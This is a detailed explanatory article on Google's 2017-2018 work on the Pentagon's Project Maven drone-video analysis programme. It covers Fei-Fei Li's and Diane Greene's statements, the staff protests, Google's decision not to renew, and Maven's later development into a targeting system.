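# Diane Greene, Fei-Fei Li and Google's 2018 decision on Project Maven

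## What was Project Maven, and how did Google come to work on it?

In September 2017 Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to organisations, took on part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Thousands of Google employees protested after they found out, and on 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the company would let the contract expire and not seek another. Six days later Google published AI Principles that ruled out work on weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025.

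### More video than anyone could watch

The military collected more drone video than its analysts could watch. A single drone of the kind flying against the Islamic State (ISIS) produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it, wrote Gregory Allen (2017), an adjunct fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Nobody ever looked at most of the data. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told a 2017 conference that adding another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible on the budget at the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*.

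Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon, thought software could do the counting. Before Maven existed, one of his colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. That was crude, but it impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

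On 26 April 2017, Work signed the founding memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the new team to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video for the campaign against ISIS. The team was to begin with object detection (software that finds and labels things such as vehicles or people in an image), classification and alerts, and to fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Shanahan became director and Cukor ran the project day to day. They started with a team of six, none of whom were AI experts.

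Cukor set out the first goal at a technology conference that summer. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the software would look for 38 classes of object, mainly ones that mattered in the fight against ISIS, and Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor also told the audience that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

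The Pentagon chose drone video partly out of caution. Outside experts had advised it to start with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Allen thought counting cars met that test, but pointed out that analysts can use the same footage to judge whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may lawfully be attacked. Much of the later argument about Google depends on how different those two uses are.

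### Cukor's third choice

The Pentagon could not build this alone, and Cukor openly said it needed commercial partners. Google seemed an unlikely one. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* reported that Google had pulled Shaft, one of several robotics companies it had bought, out of a Pentagon competition. It had also cut some of the defence contracts of Skybox, a satellite startup it bought and later sold. Shanahan joked in 2017 that Google never told the Pentagon what it had, unless someone from the company wanted to whisper in his ear.

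Google already had a connection to the Pentagon through Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, through 2017 and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Board members had an "advisory role" on Maven, according to meeting minutes quoted in Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the March 2018 Gizmodo article that first made Google's involvement public. This puts Schmidt close to the programme, but it is not evidence that he arranged the contract.

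According to Manson, Cukor initiated the contact with Google. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that Cukor saw Google as "the global A team" and wanted DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind never replied. Cukor then tried Google Brain, another of the company's AI research groups, also without success, and so went to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. The main source for this is Cukor himself, in conversations that took place every Friday for a year, long after the events. His recollections are good evidence of what he wanted, but much weaker evidence of why the two laboratories were not interested. DeepMind may have objected on principle or may simply have left an email unanswered.

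Greene was Google Cloud's chief executive, and the Maven contract was part of her push to sell cloud services to the US government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). AI was one thing Google Cloud could offer that might set it apart. The Verge's *Google is making a big machine learning and AI push in cloud* (2016) reported that in November 2016 Greene had gathered several scattered machine-learning teams into one group and put two researchers in charge of it. They were Jia Li, formerly head of research at Snap, and Fei-Fei Li, who had directed AI research at Stanford University. By the time of the Maven deal, Fei-Fei Li was Google Cloud's chief AI scientist.

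Google Cloud was also at a disadvantage because Amazon and Microsoft both offered government customers a cloud designed to hold information classified as secret, and Google did not, Conger and Cameron noted. Maven helped Google address this. Aileen Black, who worked on Google's defence sales, told colleagues that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, and called this "priceless", in an email published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Black also tied Maven directly to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Intercept took this to mean the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a planned contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Maven was therefore worth more to Google Cloud than its own fees, the size of which was later disputed.

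### A subcontract with a publicity clause

Black described a five-month race for the work among "AI heavyweights", including Amazon. Google won its share in September 2017, for an 18-month term ending in March 2019.

Google worked on Project Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology contractor in Northern Virginia that held the contract with the Pentagon. Black told colleagues that the terms prevented press releases "without our mutual consent" and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google unless Google approved.

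The subcontract through ECS hid Google's part from the public, as The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) pointed out. It is unclear whether anyone chose this route for that purpose, since technology companies often reach federal customers through an established contractor. There is clearer evidence of a wish for secrecy. In another email from September 2017, which The Intercept (2019) quoted, Black wrote of the need "to keep Google under the radar". But Black also warned that the news would eventually get out, and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms, which Google never did.

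### From video frame to analyst

To build a detector of this kind, people first label each object of interest in still images from drone footage. Allen reported that Maven's workers had labelled more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Engineers then train a neural network on those examples, adjusting it until its labels match the human ones.

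Once trained, the software takes in video as a series of still frames. It searches each frame for regions that resemble one of the classes it has learned, and marks each region with a label such as "vehicle". Tracking software can then link the marks from one frame to the next, so that a moving car keeps the same mark. An analyst checks whether the marks are right and whether they matter, and passes on what is useful. People familiar with the partly classified programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the marks helped analysts narrow their attention to potential targets, but the algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes.

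Maven worked badly at first. Manson told Hendrix that the early algorithms, sent to Somalia, judged each frame separately, so marks flickered on and off as the algorithms found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. They also picked up everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The shape of the marks mattered too, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder that a box would leave visible. According to Kraus, more than half of the early detections were wrong. Allen had reported strong praise from users in December 2017, the month the first algorithms reached the field. Manson's account is probably more reliable because it draws on hundreds of interviews and years of hindsight. If so, "human review" at this stage meant people correcting a machine that was wrong most of the time.

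It is uncertain how much of this was Google's software. Simonite (2018) noted in *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* that other companies were also working on Maven. Google's schedule called for Air Force analysts to start testing its technology in June 2018, six months after the first deployment, so the flickering marks in Somalia may well have been someone else's work. Google's algorithms did eventually reach the field, and Kraus reports that they supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

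### What Google said it was building

When the story broke in March 2018, a Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was running a pilot to supply "open source TensorFlow APIs that can assist in object recognition on unclassified data". TensorFlow is Google's free software for building machine-learning systems, and an API is an interface that lets other programs use it. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". A month later, in a statement carried by eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018), the company added that it was working on just one part of Maven, with object-recognition software that any Google Cloud customer could use.

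All of that could be accurate and still give a poor idea of the job. Anyone can download TensorFlow, so the Pentagon did not need an 18-month contract to get it. It lacked engineers who could turn a general toolkit into a detector that worked on aerial footage.

An internal Google timeline, which The Intercept obtained along with the leaked emails, describes work of that sort. The core of it was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". Google's engineers were also working with the military on the user interface, and were considering how to handle harder cases that the customer had raised. In October 2017 Shanahan visited a Google laboratory to meet 50 members of the team. The following week, on 27 October, a group from Google Cloud travelled to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the product. (Other internal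 emails, seen by Gizmodo and summarised in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), put at least 10 employees on the project. That is a minimum, so the two figures can both be right.)

The timeline is strong evidence that Google was doing custom development in close contact with its military users. But it records work in progress, so it cannot show what Google finally delivered or how well it performed. It is also consistent with Google's April statement that its models were *based on* unclassified data, since a model trained on unclassified film can later run on classified film. "Non-offensive" is the least precise part of the public description, because it concerns what the customer does with the output. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, acknowledged that the company "can not control all downstream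 uses of our technology".

In their letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the employees who protested called Maven a "customized AI surveillance engine" for tracking vehicles and other objects in "Wide Area Motion Imagery", which is footage from airborne cameras that capture roughly a whole town at once. Most of the thousands who signed cannot have worked on the project, so the letter's technical claims are second-hand. But it may be right about the type of imagery, because Greene described the contract in her post as "low-res object identification", and a car in wide-area footage can be only a few pixels across.

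The most ambitious version of what Google might have built also involved a wide view of a city. Manson says that Cukor, a colonel, wanted Google to supply a display as well as algorithms, a "Google Earth for war" that would plot what the AI found on a digital map. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a published conversation (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described a white dot that a user could click to get the coordinates and target the object. This was recalled years later, but Quartz reported in 2018, from the emails that Gizmodo had seen, that Google itself had pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool. It would have covered an entire city, followed vehicles, people and crowds in near-real time, and let the user click on a building to see everything connected with it. By Manson's account, Cukor never got his map from Google and later took the idea to the data-analysis company Palantir.

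That tool went well beyond "non-offensive uses only," and it is not clear who at Google realized this. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. But Work's founding memo mentions only intelligence and better decision-making, so a Google Cloud manager who had read nothing else could have believed the company's public description.

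The contract papers might settle the matter, but they are secret. In 2018, The Intercept requested documents on Google's part in Maven under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them, citing a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information". A year after the story broke, neither the full list of 38 classes nor the software's rate of false alarms had been published. Google had said that its part of Maven was "specifically scoped" for non-offensive purposes, but outsiders could not check whether the contract contained any such limit.

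## What did Diane Greene and Fei-Fei Li say about the contract?

Fei-Fei Li's best-known comments on Project Maven come from a private email she wrote in September 2017, soon after Google won its share of the work. Diane Greene's come mostly from staff meetings in spring 2018, as employees described them to reporters.

### The September emails

Scott Frohman, a member of Google's defence sales team, began the exchange by urgently asking what the company would say publicly about the contract. Google had no press plan. Li, Aileen Black and members of the communications team were on the thread, The Intercept reported.

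Li thought Google should publicise the deal as "a big win for GCP" (Google Cloud Platform) without saying that the Pentagon was buying AI. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, because weaponised AI was probably among the most sensitive topics in the field. She left the final decision to Greene.

Most of Li's reasons concerned the press. She wrote that the story would be "red meat to the media" and reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's recent comment that AI could cause a third world war. She said she did not know what would happen if journalists took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons or AI technologies to enable weapons". Google Cloud had spent 2017 promoting the idea of "Democratizing AI", and she and Greene had been talking about "Humanistic AI" for businesses. She wrote, "I'd be super careful to protect these very positive images."

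Black pointed out that the award was specifically for AI and that a Freedom of Information Act request could expose it. If Google had announced a cloud deal without mentioning AI, anyone who saw the contract could have accused it of hiding something. In the end, Google stayed silent, which met Li's condition about AI. But it ignored both her suggestion to announce a cloud deal and Black's warning that the news would get out anyway.

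The New York Times published parts of the emails on 30 May 2018, including the line in capitals, Li's "big win" remark and her deferral to Greene. The Intercept published more a day later, including the passages about Musk and "Humanistic AI" and Black's figures for the deal's value. Both printed the "red meat" line. The full chain is still not public, and The Intercept's copy lacked a memo Black had sent the week before about moving the Pentagon to the cloud. Someone may have raised an objection in a message that neither outlet printed.

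### Image or foresight?

Many readers took the emails as proof that Li cared about Google's image and not about what the software might do. The published lines partly support that reading. She never asks in them whether Google should be doing the work, and the harm she describes is harm to Google. Her advice also went beyond tact, because she suggested that the company present an AI contract as a cloud contract, which would have left out the one fact the public was likely to care about.

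A more sympathetic reading is that Li wrote about publicity because that was what Frohman had asked about. Google had already won the contract, and she did not claim the final say even on the press release. No published email shows anyone asking her whether Google should bid. She also predicted the trouble fairly accurately, while Black thought the "buzz" around the contract could be good for the company.

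These readings are compatible. Li saw the danger early, and the danger she wrote about was bad press. Even with no say over the contract, she could have objected to it, and as a vice president and chief scientist she was senior enough to expect a hearing. In an essay for The Atlantic adapted from her memoir, she recalls that a team of 15 was waiting for her on her first day at Google Cloud and grew to 20 times that size within 18 months. Still, a few passages from a discussion about press strategy are poor evidence of what she said or didn't say in other conversations.

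### What Li said later

When the New York Times asked Li about the emails in May 2018, she said in a short statement that she believed in "human-centered AI" and that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought was meant to weaponise AI.

In her statement, Li was firm about weapons but did not say whether she counted Maven as one. If she accepted Google's position that the software was for "non-offensive uses only", she could have made the same statement while supporting the contract. If she thought Maven did weaponise AI, her own division was doing something she considered wrong, and she did not say what she had done about it. She also did not mention her advice to keep AI out of the announcement.

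She said a little more in an interview with Wired that November, after she had left Google. She described Maven as a "convergence point" for wider worries about the power of AI and the responsibilities of Silicon Valley, and suggested that the uproar had less to do with the details of the project. That is a fair description of the public mood, but it fits the employees' protest less well, since they objected to a particular contract and wanted Google to cancel it.

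Li's 2023 memoir, *The Worlds I See*, opens on 26 June 2018, less than four weeks after Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. Li is on her way to testify about AI to a committee of the House of Representatives. In that chapter, which Macmillan released as *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, she writes that her job at Google Cloud put her "well within" the epicentre of the "techlash", the public turn against large technology companies. After almost 18 months as a Google executive, she worried that people would mistake her for "some kind of industry insider".

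Li does not name Maven in the chapter. She writes that she wanted to tell the committee that the motive behind AI development matters and should "explicitly center on human benefit". She had made a similar case in a New York Times opinion article in March 2018, the month Google's part in Maven became public. In the memoir, she recalls that the article gave facial recognition and targeted advertising as examples of worrying uses.

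The Atlantic essay covers Li's time at Google at greater length, but it does not mention Maven or the Pentagon either. It is mainly about the gap in resources between companies and universities. Li describes a 2018 meeting at Google Brain about an experiment that used 800 graphics processors at once, when her Stanford laboratory had barely more than a dozen of the best ones. She also writes about systems that nobody can fully explain and inputs designed to fool them, and warns of less oversight and "a kind of looming, digital authoritarianism". But she found her colleagues sincere and well meaning, and concluded that "these were institutional issues, not personal ones".

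One passage in the essay comes close to the Maven dispute. Li recalls "brilliant technologists who could build just about anything" but who stared blankly when someone raised the ethics of their work. The essay does not mention that thousands of Google's technologists signed a letter about the ethics of their work while she was there. The omission may mean little, since readers would not expect a full account of a defence contract in an excerpt about universities. The memoir does deal with the controversy elsewhere, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Worlds I See*. The review describes the contract as one for facial recognition, which does not match the object detection in Google's internal timeline.

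### Greene's defence

When employees raised concerns internally, Greene first defended the contract by assuring them that the software would not "operate or fly drones" and would not be used to launch weapons. The employees quoted her in their letter to Pichai, which TechSparx (2018) published, and replied that she had ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. They argued that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to help with those same tasks once it had been handed over.

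On 11 April 2018 Google held three debates on Maven, so that employees in different time zones could follow one live. Greene took part with Vint Cerf, a Google vice president who had helped design the internet's basic protocols and had once managed research at the Pentagon's research agency. Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, spoke against the contract.

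Greene defended Google's share of the work, while her opponents worried about the system the software would become part of. Detection software can affect who gets shot at without firing anything itself. In her interview with Hendrix, Katrina Manson described a case in Somalia where one of Maven's algorithms picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. She said that in a tense live operation, this could mean the difference between life and death.

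Manson's reporting has since strengthened the opponents' case. She told Hendrix that even at the beginning, the Maven team was trying to put AI on drones themselves, "or maybe even missiles", and she called the campaigners' worries "well-founded concerns". This does not show that Greene misled anyone, because Manson was describing the Pentagon's plans for the whole programme and there is no public evidence that Greene knew of them. But even if Greene's assurances were accurate about Google's contract, they could not have settled the staff's worries.

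That same week, Greene also told employees at a town hall, quite possibly one of the three debates, that she was sorry Google had signed the contract before it had internal guidelines for such work. She did not say that the contract itself was wrong. She said the company was now drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work on Maven or anything similar until they were in place. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Defense One, a news site that covers the military, and Fortune (2018) summarised it on 13 April.

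### Nine million dollars or fifteen?

Greene also argued that the contract was small. She told a staff meeting that it was worth "only" $9 million, according to the New York Times. Emails published soon afterwards by The Intercept gave larger figures. "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months," Black had written in September 2017, adding that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year".

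The $9 million and $15 million figures may measure different things. Spread evenly over 18 months, $15 million is $10 million a year, so Greene may have been giving roughly one year's income. Government customers also often fund contracts in stages, so $9 million could be what the Pentagon had committed so far and $15 million what Google would receive if every stage went ahead. Or Black's figure, written in the first days after the win, may have been an estimate that later came down.

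None of this fully clears Greene. Fortune (2018) reported that she told her staff on 1 June that "we've always said this was an 18-month contract", and an employee who had heard both statements would naturally have taken $9 million as the price of the full 18 months. Greene had a reason to choose the lowest defensible number, just as Black, who was announcing a sale to colleagues, had a reason to choose the highest. Jane Hynes, a Google Cloud spokesperson, declined to discuss the emails in detail with The Intercept. The contract papers are secret, so outsiders can't say which figure was right.

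The difference was financially minor for Google. In February 2018 the company said its cloud business was making $1 billion a quarter in revenue. At that rate, even $15 million would be about 0.25 per cent of cloud revenue over the life of the contract.

The $250 million figure is more revealing. In Black's sentence it refers to spending on the programme, which Google would have shared with ECS Federal and other companies, but The Intercept reported it as revenue Google expected for itself. If Google had kept its initial share of 50 to 60 per cent, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year. Nobody had promised Google that much, but it was reasonable to expect growth, because the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million one month after the story broke, and an unnamed senior defence official told Defense One that Maven was a "pathfinder" that could lead to more work for Google.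 Greene's "only" may have been accurate about the price of the first contract, but it left out the prospect of further work, which was the main reason her sales team had wanted the contract.

### Leaving Google Cloud

Li and Greene both left Google Cloud within eight months of the decision not to renew the Maven contract, but the evidence mostly suggests that Maven was not why Li left. Google Cloud announced on 10 September 2018 that she was returning to Stanford "as originally planned" and would stay on as an adviser. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google employee, was to take over as head of AI at the end of the year. BusinessLIVE's *Fei-Fei Li, Google’s AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) reported that she was leaving "after controversy" over the Pentagon deal, which is true of the timing but is not evidence that the controversy caused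 her departure.

The dates support Google's account that Li's departure was planned, though a company has an obvious motive to describe an awkward departure that way. Li kept her professorship while she was at Google and spent her Fridays at Stanford. Her profile at Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute lists her sabbatical as January 2017 to September 2018, which matches the 21 months in her memoir. She also writes in the memoir that in June 2018 she was "only months away" from going back full-time. These accounts all date from after the protests, so they don't rule out that she once considered staying longer. But universities do not usually let professors stay away indefinitely, and nobody has produced evidence that Maven shortened her time at Google.

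Greene announced her departure in a company blog post on 16 November 2018. She wrote that she had told friends and family she would do the job for two years, had stayed for three, and now wanted to turn to mentoring and education. Thomas Kurian, until recently a senior executive at Oracle, joined Google Cloud later that month and took over from her early in 2019. Greene kept her seat on Alphabet's board until that June. Google Cloud was still well behind Amazon and Microsoft when she left. That would be as plausible a reason for a change of chief executive as the row over Maven, but there is no public evidence that either led to her departure.

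## Why did Google decide not to renew, and what happened to the work?

Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after three months of protest by its staff, and Greene told employees that the backlash was the reason. The Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, and other companies built Maven into the targeting system that the US military now uses worldwide.

### From an internal post to a public letter

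In one of the first revolts at Google Cloud in 2018, nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", which keeps one customer's data and computing on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. The revolt was not directly about Maven, but Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group had only managed to reduce the feature's scope.

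Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine", and four current and former employees described their refusal as a catalyst for the Maven protests. All four were anonymous, and Bloomberg dated the refusal only to "earlier this year", so it is hard to say how much of the protest it caused. Google could easily have found other engineers to build the feature, so the nine probably had more effect by setting an example for their colleagues than by withholding their own work.

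Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about Maven until February, five months after Google signed the contract. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website. The news spread on an internal mailing list in the last week of the month. Conger and Cameron, who broke the story in Gizmodo on 6 March, reported that some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions the company ought to discuss.

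The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai became public on 4 April, with more than 3,000 signatures. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed it in full. The letter demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

The letter opposed Maven on both moral and business grounds. Its signers wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", and warned that Maven would irreparably damage the company's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". They did not accept Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as a justification, arguing that Google's history and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

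By mid-May nearly 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen were resigning, reported Gizmodo (2018), which called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of those leaving thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. Google had promised staff an update on its ethics policy within weeks but had not given one. Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and its handling of diversity also contributed to the resignations.

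Academics joined in that month with an open letter addressed to Pichai, Greene, Li and Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive. It had more than 90 signatories on release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 by 25 June. The letter, ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, asked Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did four computer scientists from Stanford, Li's university.

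The academics went further than the employees in explaining what might go wrong. They worried about "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because of patterns of behaviour seen from the air rather than anything they are known to have done. They argued that more accurate image analysis would not make such strikes lawful. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. Their fear that Google might combine its users' data with military surveillance was more speculative, and the letter gave no evidence that anyone planned to do so.

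The New York Times reported on 30 May that DeepMind employees had also protested against the contract, and that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the company barred any military or surveillance use of its technology. This makes it more likely that DeepMind's silence when Cukor approached it in 2017 was a matter of principle.

### The case for staying

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, defended military work by telling staff it was better for peace if the world's armed forces were intertwined with international organisations like Google than if they worked only with nationalistic defence contractors, according to the same New York Times article. This is a serious argument, but it depends on Google having some influence over what its customer did. As a subcontractor on a secret programme, Google had little obvious influence beyond refusing to build things.

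Google also told staff and reporters that the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work. An opinion article in The Star, *Google’s decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018), argued that software like Maven's could make drone strikes more accurate, so withdrawing was a defeat for "the cause of limiting civilian casualties in war".

Google claimed to be supplying only open-source software, so another argument was that the Pentagon could keep using it whether or not Google helped. But the Pentagon also wanted Google's engineers, who therefore had good reason to feel responsible for the result.

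Much less is known about the employees who agreed with Brin. They had speakers at the April debates, and Bloomberg calculated that the petition's 4,000 or so signatures came from roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. The other 95 per cent were not necessarily supporters, since people have many reasons for not signing a petition against their employer. In a survey of 524 AI researchers, published by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in 2021, most respondents opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses. They were not a sample of Google's staff, but their answers help explain why so much of the argument was about whether Maven counted as a weapon.

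### What Greene announced on 1 June

Greene announced the decision at "Weather Report", Google Cloud's weekly staff meeting. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said. According to three people who spoke to Gizmodo, she added that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes these remarks.

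This fell well short of the letter's demands. Google would finish the existing contract, which was only about halfway through its term. The Intercept reported that Google had not committed to forgo other military AI contracts. Kate Conger of Gizmodo pointed out on PBS News Hour two days later that employees had asked for cancellation from the beginning and had not got it.

Reports differed on when the contract would end. Associated Press (2018) gave the end of 2019, while a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune gave March 2019. March is almost certainly right. Associated Press was summarising other outlets, including BuzzFeed News. The BuzzFeed story, Alba's *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, cited a source familiar with the meeting who quoted Greene as saying that the contract "ends in March of 2019". An 18-month contract signed in September 2017 would also run out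 that month. Associated Press may have turned "will end in 2019" into "the end of 2019".

### Why Google gave way

The staff protest was probably the main reason Google didn't renew. Greene's explanation points to it, and Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google was hoping to head off a rebellion. But the "backlash" Greene cited also covers bad press, which is hard to separate from the protest because much of what reporters published came from employees.

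Google had probably been moving towards the decision for some time, and the leaks may only have hurried it. Greene made her announcement two days after the first leaked emails appeared, which makes the press look decisive. But she had promised in April, well before the leaks, to take on no more such work without ethical principles, and those principles were ready to publish within a week of her announcement.

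Fear of the press affected what executives told their own staff. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal note, which Bloomberg saw, that she "did not always have accurate information" about Maven. She had said the contract was worth $9 million "when it actually was a different number". The passages Bloomberg quoted don't give the correct figure. Greene wrote that in the past she would have corrected it sooner, but that the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

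The risk to recruitment, which the employees' letter had warned about, was greater than the risk from the resignations themselves. One of those resigning said they could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Losing a dozen people out of roughly 80,000 was trivial, and Gizmodo did not report that any of them was a leading AI researcher.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, made a broader version of this argument in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which looked at six years of campaigns. Belfield attributed their success to a strong shared culture and to the bargaining power workers had because AI talent was scarce. This fits the Maven episode well, but a study of public campaigns can't show what Google's executives were considering in May 2018, or whether they would have given way if researchers had been easier to replace.

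Google's later actions also suggest that it took internal organising seriously. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said that the company learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication, and that it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She is a critic of Google, and the company may have had other reasons, but news of Maven had spread through these channels.

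Dropping Maven would cost Google little money directly, but the project could have led to much larger contracts. Google gave up Maven but kept bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's big cloud contract, until October. Fortune (2018) reported that Google said it withdrew because it disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner and was not certain that the work would fit its new AI Principles. Google was also less likely to win because it lacked security approvals. It probably would not have kept bidding for four months after June if it had decided then to give up military customers altogether.

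### Where Google's algorithms went

Shortly before the contract expired, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, emailed staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run part of it on Google's cloud. According to The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, Walker said the company would use "basic compute service" rather than Google's AI products, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved this.

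Google stopped building AI for Maven but was willing to rent out computers for it. Walker did not say how Google would be paid. Someone who objected only to Google's engineers designing detection software could accept this arrangement. But the employees who signed the letter had asked Google to stay out of "the business of war" altogether, so for them it was a retreat.

According to Kraus, Maven's software reached more than 60 sites during 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after March 2019 while a different company maintained them. This arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped the work.

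Kraus does not name the company, but it was very likely Xnor.ai, a Seattle startup. The Information reported that Apple ended Xnor.ai's work on Maven after acquiring it, and Business Insider dated the purchase to January 2020, with a reported price of $200 million. If so, the Pentagon lost two suppliers of the same algorithms in less than a year.

Neither loss stopped the programme. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* predicted this in 2018, because Microsoft and Amazon had competed for Maven work and had not met the same resistance from their staff. Katrina Manson said in an interview for The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that both companies took on a much bigger role in producing the algorithms and supplying the computing power.

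### Palantir and the map

Palantir took over a different part of the work planned for Google, the digital map Cukor had wanted. Cukor had known the company since about 2009 and had helped bring its software to Afghanistan in 2011. Once it was clear Google would not renew, he called Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch.

Palantir was reluctant at first. Manson told The Verge that people at Palantir did not believe AI would take off, and did not want to make "a fancy user interface" when their business was analysing data. Cukor persuaded them, and over about six months Palantir developed a pilot in competition with other companies. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He strongly denied it, and Manson told Hendrix that, as far as she understood, nobody had upheld the accusation. She also said that he had always expected Palantir to win, and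 that he spent hours at its offices on Friday nights.

The result was the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one screen and helps users pick targets and match weapons to them. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to look for Russian equipment. The algorithms, trained on deserts, could not recognise tanks in snow, so the Americans collected new satellite images and quickly had the algorithms retrained. On one day that year, they passed 267 "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. The Americans chose that term to avoid saying that the United States was supplying targets.

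Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before.

Part of what the academics predicted in 2018 has come true. Manson told The Verge that the 18th Airborne Corps used to have a human at six key steps in its targeting process, and that with Maven it cut these to two, the decision to act and the action itself. A person still decides whether to strike, but one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

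### Did the withdrawal cost lives?

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had not used Maven in the strike. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance, writing in a LinkedIn post quoted by Kraus that "those ten Afghan civilians would have been alive" if there had been no delay in putting AI on drone camera feeds.

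That would be true only if Google's departure delayed Maven substantially and the software could have prevented this particular mistake. A substantial delay is possible, since the Pentagon had to replace Google and then its successor. But Maven had many problems besides its early errors. It fitted badly into old military systems, and Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky" for years.

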